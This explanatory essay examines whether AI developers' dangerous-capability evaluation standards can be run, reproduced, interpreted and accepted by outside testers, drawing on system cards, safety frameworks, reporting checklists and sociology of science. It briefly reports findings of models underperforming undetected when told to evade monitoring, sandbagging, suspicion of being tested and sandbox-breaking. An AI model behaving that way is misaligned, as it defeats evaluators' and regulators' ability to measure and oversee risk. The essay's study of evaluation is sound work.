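# Whether dangerous-capability evaluation standards transfer from AI developers to outside regulators and testers

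## Dangerous-capability tests and four senses of transfer

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, design these tests, run them on their own models and decide what result counts as dangerous. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test the same models, and some independent organisations do similar work. An outside tester is any body other than the developer that tests a model, whether a government institute, a non-profit or a company.

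An outside tester can take over a developer's test, adapt it or write a new one. Taking over the test saves work and makes results comparable, provided its results mean the same thing outside the company as inside. The problem of transfer is whether that condition holds. An evaluation standard is the agreed way to run a test and the rule for what its result shows. The standard transfers when a group that did not make it can run the test, reproduce its results, interpret them the same way and accept them.

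In older industries, the government often sets the standard first. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of the car industry, where a US federal agency runs crash tests, shares the data and prescribes national safety standards. AI developers, by contrast, were already using tests and danger levels when governments got involved.

### An invented test with twenty networks

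An invented example introduces the basic terms. A developer is about to release a new model, and its staff worry that criminals will use it against water companies. They begin with a threat model, a stated account of who could use a model to cause which harm, and by what steps. In theirs, one person with a laptop and no hacking training follows the model's guidance to enter a small water company's office network through an outdated server. The person then steals a password, crosses into the network that controls the pumps and shuts them down.

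Nobody can try that on a real water company, so the staff build twenty small simulated networks, each with weaknesses of the kind in the threat model, and hide a short string of text on the machine that stands in for the pump controller. If the model returns the string, it got in. Security specialists call this format "capture the flag". The AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, uses it extensively, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of its first year. The format can test many skills at different levels of difficulty, and a program can score the results.

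A model that fails such a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have set up the test badly. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, training or more attempts. The developer's staff write detailed instructions and switch off the filters that make the model refuse hacking requests. They also build a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, sets its limits and collects its answers during a test. This harness gives the model a command line, a file for notes, two hours per attempt and three attempts at each network.

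The staff tune all of this on five practice networks, separate from the twenty test networks, because tuning on the test itself would inflate the score. The AI Security Institute separates its practice and test tasks for the same reason, but it worried more about scores that were too low. It wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might, and that future systems might even be manipulated to fail particular tests.

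The score is the number of networks, out of twenty, in which at least one attempt captures the flag. The score is hard to interpret on its own, so the staff collect baselines. Untrained volunteers with a search engine solve two networks on average, and professional security testers solve eighteen.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. This developer's threshold is crossed when the model enables an untrained person to break into a small utility. That description can't be compared directly with a test score, so the staff decide before the run that a result of twelve networks out of twenty will count as crossing the threshold. The institute likewise set itself the long-term goal of having a set of evaluations for each threshold and defining in advance which results lie above it.

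The model solves nine networks, so the developer releases it with its ordinary safeguards. The developer's safety framework is a published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. Under that framework, a score of twelve would have delayed the release until the developer had added identity checks and closer monitoring for hacking requests. The developer reports the score of nine in the model's system card, a document published with the model that includes its safety test results.

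How far the figure of nine applies to water companies depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The simulated networks are easier than real ones in one respect, because they have no staff who might notice an intruder. They are also tidier, with one clear goal and a known way in. The AI Security Institute accepts that testers often have to use such proxies, since trying out large-scale harm directly would itself be dangerous, but it wants evidence and expert judgement that each proxy is a fair one.

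Real evaluations also combine several kinds of test. The institute uses question sets graded by software, specialists who probe a model by hand (red teaming), and human uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others use existing tools such as internet search. An uplift study would come closer to the invented threat model than the twenty networks do, because that threat model involves a person using a model, while the networks test the model alone. It would also take far longer. The institute estimated one to two weeks for its quick automated round, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest round. It advised against making strong claims from automated tests alone, so a careful reader would use the score of nine out of twenty to decide whether to test further, not to draw conclusions about water companies.

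### Three things called a standard

A "standard" for these tests may mean a written procedure, a unit of measurement or a criterion for how much evidence is enough. People often respond to an argument about one of these meanings with an argument about another.

A written procedure for the twenty networks would describe how to build them, which tools the model gets and how many attempts it has. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released a draft of this kind, *Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for public comment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a consortium NIST convenes also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that it submits to the standards process led by the private sector.

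A unit or reference lets people compare quantities, as the metre does for length. "Networks solved" is a poor unit, since one network may be ten times as hard as the next, and one tester's twenty networks may be harder than another's. One attempt at a better unit is the time horizon used by METR, an independent testing organisation. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's staff still had to estimate task difficulty and collect human baselines for their latest round of tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

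A criterion for enough evidence sets the point at which a conclusion can be drawn. Criminal courts use "beyond reasonable doubt", and the invented developer uses twelve networks out of twenty. Even a careful procedure can't determine this number, because somebody has to judge how bad a successful attack would be, how likely the test is to miss a dangerous model, and how much would be lost by holding back a harmless one.

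An evaluation standard, as defined above, combines a procedure with a criterion and uses some unit for the score. Two organisations can therefore follow the same document exactly and still have different standards.

### Four senses of transfer

To say that a standard has transferred can mean any of four things:

- Running: outsiders can run the test.
- Reproducing: they get the same result.
- Interpreting: they read the result the same way.
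- Accepting: they accept the maker's authority to set the test.

Suppose a government institute wants to run the twenty-network test on the same model. It needs the network files, the harness, enough computing power and a version of the model without its filters. The developer may refuse to share the networks, with some reason, because a model that has seen the solutions in training will score well without having the skill. Shared software solves part of the problem. The AI Security Institute built Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, for use well beyond its own staff. But outside testers still depend on the company for the model itself. The Associated Press notes that the large developers can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

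Say the developer hands over everything except one detail: nobody wrote down that the model had three attempts at each network. The institute's staff think a determined criminal would keep trying, and they allow ten. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take p to be 0.18 on every network. Three attempts then solve a network with probability 0.45, or about nine networks in twenty, while ten attempts solve it with probability 0.86, or about seventeen. The threshold was twelve. Outsiders have run the test and the model has not changed, yet its result has moved from safely below the line to far above it. (Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the jump would then be smaller, because extra attempts do little for a network that the model has almost no chance of solving.)

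The score also varies by chance. With three attempts and the same p, the number of solved networks has a standard deviation of about 2.2 across runs, and roughly one run in eight would reach twelve by luck. Repeatability is agreement between runs by one tester, and reproducibility is agreement between different testers. A developer that has run its test only once knows neither. Access alone does not settle the matter. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published just after leading companies promised outsiders more access, makes this point in its title.

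Suppose both sides use three attempts and both find that the model succeeds on nine of the twenty networks. The developer's staff conclude that the model is below the threshold. The institute's staff notice that all nine networks have the same weakness, a reused password, and that the model failed on every network without it. If most small water companies reuse passwords, the model is nearly perfect at the attack that matters, and the average over twenty networks has hidden this. The developer replies that it chose the mixture of weaknesses carefully and that anyone can find a pattern afterwards. Both sides have reproduced the number, but they disagree about what it shows. The AI Security Institute met a milder form of this problem in practice. It found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, and concluded that a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much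 a model could help in the others. In its view, evaluators need a detailed threat model to turn results into assessments of risk, and these threat models are hard to share because they often contain secret information.

People with similar training agree more easily on how to read a test result. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share methods, beliefs about causes and criteria for valid knowledge. Staff at a developer and at a technical institute may well belong to the same community, but a ministry's lawyers or the engineers who run the pumps may not.

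Finally, imagine a regulator whose experts agree with the developer on everything so far. They ran the test, got nine and take this to mean that an untrained person with the model would get into a fair number of poorly maintained networks and fail at most others. But they reject twelve as the line and set it at six, because they say a company that earns money from the release has no standing to decide how many break-ins the public should put up with. More measurement can't settle this dispute, because it is about who may set the line. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, raised a similar objection, telling the Associated Press that decisions "of immense public consequence" should be explained in public.

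A standard can transfer in one sense without first transferring in another. For example, a minister can accept a developer's result of "nine, below threshold" on trust when nobody outside the company has run any tests. Authority would then have transferred without any check on the result, and observers could easily mistake this for success.

### Who tests and who regulates

A regulator can legally compel a company to act. A testing body without that power can measure, publish and advise, but it needs the company's consent to access anything the company has not released. Most bodies in this field lack the power to compel.

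Developers build the models, write their own tests and thresholds, and control access to unreleased systems. In the United States they do this largely under voluntary promises. The Associated Press reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a research body inside the government, not a regulator. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department, which covered science and technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the end of 2026, the prime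 minister offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and asks them to be transparent. The institute thought the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. It does want to make standards, and according to the same release it will give details of new international ones.

The American institute has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tasked it with helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national-security risks (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). Since October 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation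 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which matches the wording of an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov still places the center within NIST, and the guidance it helped write on incidents during AI training and testing is voluntary.

The center's independence is uncertain. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from an unnamed official of a plan to move three senior staff to the White House. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In November 2026, the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and that alone limits how many developers' tests it could rerun.

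The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluations and require changes, and a developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the office rejects a company's threshold, the company therefore has a legal problem, whereas the same judgement from government testers in London or Washington would be advice.

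METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that specialises in testing how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Other independent testers include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. None of them has legal powers. They can test a public model without permission, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November 2026 for skills relevant to AI research, but before release the developer decides how much access they get.

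The government bodies meet in an international network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members compare methods and have run joint tests, but the network is a forum, not a regulator. Some also use it to pursue national interests. NIST said in February 2026 that its center would use the network to press for the best measurement science and also to "advocate for U.S. interests".

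## What developers publish about their own tests

Outsiders learn about a developer's tests mainly from its safety framework and its system cards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all of its models together. These documents are good evidence of how a company's staff design tests and what they conclude from them, but much weaker evidence of how well the staff ran the tests, because the company is describing its own work.

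### One biology evaluation, step by step

In November 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had "CB-2" capabilities, its term for capabilities related to novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 covers known weapons). Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

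The threat model behind CB-2 is a well-resourced group that uses an AI model in place of very rare expertise. A public card can only outline how such a group would get from an idea to a weapon, because a full account would help a real group do it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the exercise covers the hardest steps in that process.

The teams worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths (a group of metals), and submitted written reports. Both topics look like harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Each scenario had 16 participants, who apparently had 16 hours for the task. An outsider could design a similar exercise but could not repeat this one from the quoted results, which don't include the instructions or how Anthropic chose the teams.

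The baseline is an estimate by graders, who judged that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. A control group working without the model would have tested these opinions. The rise from 8.4 days is also hard to interpret, because the estimate depends on what the teams submitted, and a longer report would raise it even if the model were no better. Another tester could ask its own graders for an estimate, but could not tell whether a different answer came from the model, the teams or the graders.

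Anthropic reports that teams had significant operational difficulties during elicitation, which it attributes at least partly to its products and tools rather than to the model's ability. A group with better software might get more out of the same model, but the quoted results include no estimate of how much more. Anthropic's card for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, gives more specific details about an automated test on designing RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), while human participants were told to spend no more than two or three hours. Because the card states these limits, readers can at least ask whether higher ones would raise the score.

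An outsider also needs the right version of the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable, the public version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. A biology test run on Fable would therefore partly measure Opus 5. Three outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, tested the underlying model before its release.

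The graders also scored the reports for feasibility, and none has so far scored above 3 out of 10. Anthropic says the model helps a great deal with literature review and data analysis but misjudges which ideas are new and which technical details matter. The decision depends heavily on the graders' expert judgement, which is probably the hardest part for an outsider to reproduce. Another panel might give the same report a 5, since a specialist's sense of what would work in a laboratory is difficult to write down.

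Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. thezvi agrees but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion. The hypothetical developer in the network example set its cutoff before the run. Without such a cutoff, an outsider could repeat every measurement in the expert exercise, get the same numbers and still not know which decision follows from them.

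The line seems to be missing partly because of policy. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of an earlier Anthropic card, describes the safety framework that the company adopted in February 2026 as putting less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. There is a case for this, since the same summary notes that the model covered by that card had reached the top of many concrete tests, and a cut-off is useless on a test that every new model passes. But an overall assessment is much harder for an outsider to check than a number, and it can be a close call even for the company. Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

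### The same result under different frameworks

A regulator that receives results from several companies wants "dangerous" to mean the same thing in each report. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) places passages from twelve companies' frameworks side by side. The table below breaks down three overlapping definitions, as worded in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

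| Company and threshold | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | They create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Not stated in the definition |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | They create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
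| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic has since replaced its framework, and CB-1 now covers roughly what CBRN-3 did.

Suppose biology students in a trial try to grow a harmless virus that is about as hard to make as a known dangerous one. With the tools of 2021, 10% succeed. With AI models that are already public, 28% succeed, and with the new model, 30% succeed.

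Under its definition, OpenAI would compare 30% with 10%. The success rate has tripled, so the company would probably call the help "meaningful" and place the model at High. Google DeepMind would make nearly the same comparison, but its threshold is based on expected harm, which is roughly the number of attempts, times the rise in the chance of success, times the harm from a success. The trial measures only the rise in the chance of success. If one group makes an attempt each decade and a success would kill a thousand people, a rise of 20 percentage points means 200 extra expected deaths per decade. With ten attempts per decade, it means 2,000. Somebody has to estimate the number of attempts and then decide how many deaths count as severe.

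Anthropic's old definition requires that people can also deploy the weapon, which the students never tried. The definition also doesn't specify a baseline. The model helps a lot compared with 2021 but adds two percentage points compared with what is already public. So the same trial puts the model over OpenAI's threshold and leaves the other two decisions open. All three companies might add safeguards as a precaution, but an outside tester could not work that out from the definitions.

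If each developer compares its new model with the models already on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total becomes large. Using a baseline fixed in 2021 prevents this, but it can require costly safeguards on a model that gives criminals almost nothing they don't already have. Some documents include both comparisons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, credits Anthropic's August 2026 report with covering both the absolute risk and the added risk given other companies' models.

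The expert exercise with Mythos 5.2 produces a similar disagreement at the higher levels. In the passages that METR collected, Microsoft rates a model High if it gives an expert "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a novel threat. Saving an expert team 15 days of work might well count. OpenAI's Critical level requires that the model enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, and feasibility scores of 3 or less suggest that it does not. But OpenAI also rates a model Critical if it could make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment, and an exercise with human teams can't settle whether it could. Microsoft could therefore rate the model High, and OpenAI could require further testing, even though Anthropic judged its own threshold "not crossed".

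The risk labels are also misleading because developers define them differently. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices help with known weapons. Microsoft uses High for help to a person with a science education, and Critical if a model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

These differences matter because a threshold can change how a company works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, but requires most safeguards for a High model only before release. The company says it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the saved versions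 of the model, monitored its full working and made it pass an alignment test before staff could use it. If a tester rated the same model High, that rating would imply that much of this was optional during development.

Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing two of the company's 2026 decisions first has to check that both used the same definition of the threshold.

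### Where the companies agree

The companies agree most about the outline of a framework. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common concerns.

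Agreement is lowest on elicitation, with only seven frameworks including an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. This makes results harder to compare, since the number of attempts alone could decide the outcome of the invented network test. The companies also differ on whether thresholds should be numerical. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most others, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, calls for risk tiers that are "measurable".

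The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, has tried to describe their common methods. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes three types of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model considered safe, the developer can infer that it is safe too.
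- A bottleneck assessment tests a skill whose absence, according to experts, keeps people from doing severe harm. If novices fail mainly at laboratory work, testers check whether the model can guide them through it.
- A threat simulation assessment has people carry out a large part of a harmless version of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compares how often they succeed.

The Forum suggests trying these methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive, moving to the next when the cheaper one can't rule out danger. Anthropic's documents contain clear examples of relative assessment. For Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of Mythos 5, and it kept the protections it already used for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 card that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests.

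Assessing a model by comparing it with one already assessed saves the developer a lot of work, but it makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to adopt. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 a much less clear case than earlier models. An outsider who thought the risk from Mythos 5 was too high could accept every test result for Opus 5 and still reject Anthropic's conclusion, because the comparison shows only that Opus 5 is no riskier than Mythos 5.

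The expert exercise with Mythos 5.2 is harder to classify. It resembles a threat simulation, but its quoted results use the graders' estimates in place of a comparison group working without the model. The Forum accepts that the boundary between bottleneck tests and simulations is imprecise.

The Frontier Model Forum also lists good practices for making scores reliable. Testers should prompt the models they compare in the same way, make sure the questions were not in the training data, and run tests several times with varied wording. They should also check whether a low score reflects a refusal or a model deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). These practices are sensible, but the Forum does not turn them into a fixed procedure. It says any method may be equally valid if it rigorously connects evidence to safety conclusions. It also presents the report as a view of the field rather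 than a description of any one company, so the report is evidence of what its members consider good practice, not of what each of them does. The industry shares terms for describing tests but has no common procedure or rule for how much evidence is enough.

### Checklists for better reports

Even if companies use different tests, they can at least describe them fully. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a six-part reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

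| Part | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat model that the test concerns; any results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability; an example question with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, their type and the scoring method; the origin of the grading criteria and the checks on their quality. For human graders: who they are, how they grade and how far they agree. For an automated grader: the underlying model and any changes to it, the grading process, and whether anyone compared it with humans or other graders |
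| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test and any adaptations to them; the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail |
| Model performance | Representative figures such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | For a human baseline: the sample and its recruitment, its scores and any differences from the model's test, and how testers got people to perform well. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
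| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; findings that would overturn it, and whether the developer registered them in advance; predictions of near-term performance; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

Omitting small details from a report can make a familiar test unrecognisable to outsiders. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which the company tested on ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but an outsider who ran the original would get scores that aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

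The standard would have prevented one of the failures in the invented network test, because the developer would have reported how many attempts it allowed. The developer would also have stated the uncertainty, so the government institute would have seen that a difference of two networks might be due to chance. The standard would not have exposed the weakness that all the solved networks shared, because a report could satisfy the checklist with one example network and an average score. Outsiders need results for each task to see that kind of pattern.

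STREAM's first version is for benchmarks, though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. One STREAM item still covers what thezvi found missing for Mythos 5.2, a statement of which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

Audit cards ask more about the circumstances of a test. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, built their template from 25 earlier works and refined it in interviews with experts. Three principles apply throughout. Testers should justify their choices, state their assumptions (for instance about how a test score relates to harm in the world) and admit the limitations of their findings. The template then asks for six kinds of information:

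- Who did the testing, including their expertise and background.
- What they tested and for what purpose, whether they will repeat it, and what changes would make the findings out of date.
- How they ran the test, and how a reader should interpret the scores.
- What access and resources they had. This includes whether safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they could use.
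- The integrity of the process, meaning how the testers were chosen and who paid them.
- Whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can get corrections.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 real reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. Each item got 0 if it was missing, 1 if the information was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. The average across all items was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and methods (1.15), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Scores varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44.

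Outside testers also scored low, so handing tests to an outside body doesn't automatically produce a better account of them. The published scores average about 0.8 for the thirteen developer reports and just under 1.0 for the seven by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. All seven scored zero on integrity, and the only three reports that gave any information about selection and payment came from developers.

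The reports in the study all predate the 2026 system cards, and some, such as the paper on DeepSeek R1, mainly introduce a new model rather than report on dangerous capabilities. It is fair to conclude that reports from that period often left out information an outsider would need, particularly about access, but the exact averages are weak evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI publish today.

### What a complete report cannot show

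Both checklists measure disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues state that theirs does not address the quality of the underlying evaluation. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a report that said nobody had reviewed the work and explained why. A poor test that is thoroughly reported can therefore score higher than a careful test with a short write-up.

Readers usually can't find errors in how a company ran its tests unless the company announces them. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 22 it revised its figures on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had run them with a wrong configuration. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but for nineteen days the original figures looked as reliable as the rest, and someone could have found the mistake only by running the test again.

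In the same card, OpenAI warns that its scores for how safely models respond to harmful requests are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and data keep changing. It therefore retests older models alongside the new one. Outsiders usually have only the published numbers, so they can't retest older models to make a comparison the company left out.

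The model can also distort a result. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform in tests without being caught. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer can therefore run a test exactly as described, report it honestly and still get a score that is too low, although neither finding shows that a model hid a dangerous ability in an actual evaluation.

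### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons for leaving details of their tests out of what they publish. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an early statement of good practice, gives three main ones. Details of a test on weapons may help someone build them. A developer that knows a test well can tune its model to pass. Published questions can leak into the training data of later models. The brief adds that the law may protect some of the information.

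Its proposed compromise is to publish some of the questions and hide the rest. This can work well, but much depends on who picks the published questions. Suppose a fifth of the questions are badly written. If an outsider draws ten at random from a large set, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, so the outsider will probably discover the problem. If the developer picks the ten, it can choose only sound ones. Publishing some questions also lets testers check for memorisation, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard hidden ones has probably seen the public ones before.

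McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share the most sensitive material privately. A developer would leave it out of the public report, give it to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

Sharing test questions privately with a government institute seems to be a good solution for hazardous content. These institutes already handle secret information about weapons, and one more well-protected copy adds little risk compared with publication. Private sharing also solves most of the leakage problem, provided the institute tests only the developer's own model. If it tests a competitor's model through the competitor's servers, the competitor could store the questions. The institute would need either a promise that the competitor won't keep them or a copy of the model to run on the institute's own computers.

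The risk of gaming is a weaker reason for withholding a test from an institute. The company that wrote the test often has the strongest motive to tune a model to it, and already has all the questions. Sharing them with an institute that trains no competing models lets nobody else cheat. If anything, the risk of gaming is a reason for the institute to write some secret questions of its own.

Sharing material privately does not guarantee that a result can be reproduced. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not be enough to reproduce a result if the test used a private version of the model, private questions or private software around the model (the harness). An institute that receives the questions but not the harness can judge whether the questions are sensible but not whether the score is right. The institute's published statement should therefore say whether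 it read the material, reran the test or did both.

The public also has to trust the third party, and judging by the audit-card scores, outside testers have been slow to explain how developers chose them and who paid. Someone has to ask for the material, too. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report in redacted form. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, may request an external review of the report, but according to thezvi it had not done so.

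## Why standards of evidence belong to communities

Even after full disclosure, readers must decide whether the evidence is good enough. Since the 1960s, several historians and sociologists of science have argued that people learn how to judge this from the community that trains them, and that no community can justify its criteria to outsiders without relying on some criteria of its own. If they are right, a group could publish everything it did and still fail to convince competent outsiders, even if both sides were careful and honest.

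### Criteria learned inside a group

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, gave this argument its best-known form in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists in a mature field share what he called a paradigm, which includes admired past solutions and the habits students acquire by working through them. Students of mechanics solve hundreds of problems about pendulums and inclined planes and learn what a good answer looks like, though few could state it as a rule. When two paradigms compete, the supporters of each judge the rival by criteria that their own paradigm favours, so each side can conclude that its own paradigm is better. Kuhn concluded that in such a choice "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

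He later made the claim more precise in an essay published in 1977, where he listed five criteria that scientists of all schools share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These criteria often fail to settle disputes because they are vague and conflict with one another. One of his examples is the astronomy of Copernicus, which was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus explained more simply why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Two astronomers could accept all five criteria and still disagree about which system was simpler, or about how much simplicity mattered.

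Barry Barnes and David Bloor went further in "Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge" (1982). Both belonged to a group at Edinburgh that studied knowledge with "an explanatory causal orientation", as Bloor told Briatte (2007). An essay on their text by Future Based singles out its "equivalence postulate", which holds that all beliefs are on a par with respect to the causes of their credibility. Someone explaining why chemists came to believe in oxygen should look for the same kinds of cause (training, trusted colleagues, experiments they had seen) as someone explaining why earlier chemists believed in phlogiston, which does not exist. The postulate does not imply that all beliefs are equally true.

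Barnes and Bloor argued that nobody can justify even logic, which might seem to hold for everyone, without using it. Lewis Carroll illustrated the difficulty in an 1895 story. A tortoise accepts "if A, then B" and A, but refuses to conclude B until Achilles writes down a rule that permits the step. Achilles adds the rule as a third premise. The tortoise accepts it too, then asks for another rule that permits the step from all three. The tortoise can repeat this request however many rules Achilles adds, so at some point a person has to draw the conclusion without a further rule.

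The argument about standards can be set out in four steps:

1. Evidence supports a conclusion only in combination with criteria for what counts as evidence and how much of it is enough.
2. People acquire these criteria through training and practice in a community.
3. Anyone who defends the criteria has to use criteria, whether the same ones or others learned in the same way.
4. So no defence of a standard is independent of every community.

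On this argument, even a standard that an organisation presents as valid for everyone has authority only among people who already share enough of the criteria behind it, and its merits alone can't explain why it spreads. The standard could still be a good one. In *What's wrong with relativism?*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1998) credits the physicist Jean Bricmont with separating two ideas that critics often confuse. Philosophical relativists hold that the truth of a statement depends on who interprets it. Methodological relativists set the question of truth aside while they study how people come to believe something. This argument about standards needs only the methodological version.

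The argument's weak point is the move from circularity to disagreement. Even if no community can justify logic or arithmetic without circularity, nearly all of them infer and count the same way, so the circularity rarely leads to disagreement. How far standards of evidence differ between groups is an empirical question that philosophical argument can't settle.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied physicists who were all trying to build a Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. This gas laser works at ordinary air pressure, where electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. By early 1968, a Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls "Origin" had solved this problem by sending very short pulses across the tube, and it announced the result two years later. The equipment was fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000,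 and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He interviewed staff at all of them and later at five laboratories in North America. The TEA laser suited his purpose because everyone agreed that success meant a working laser.

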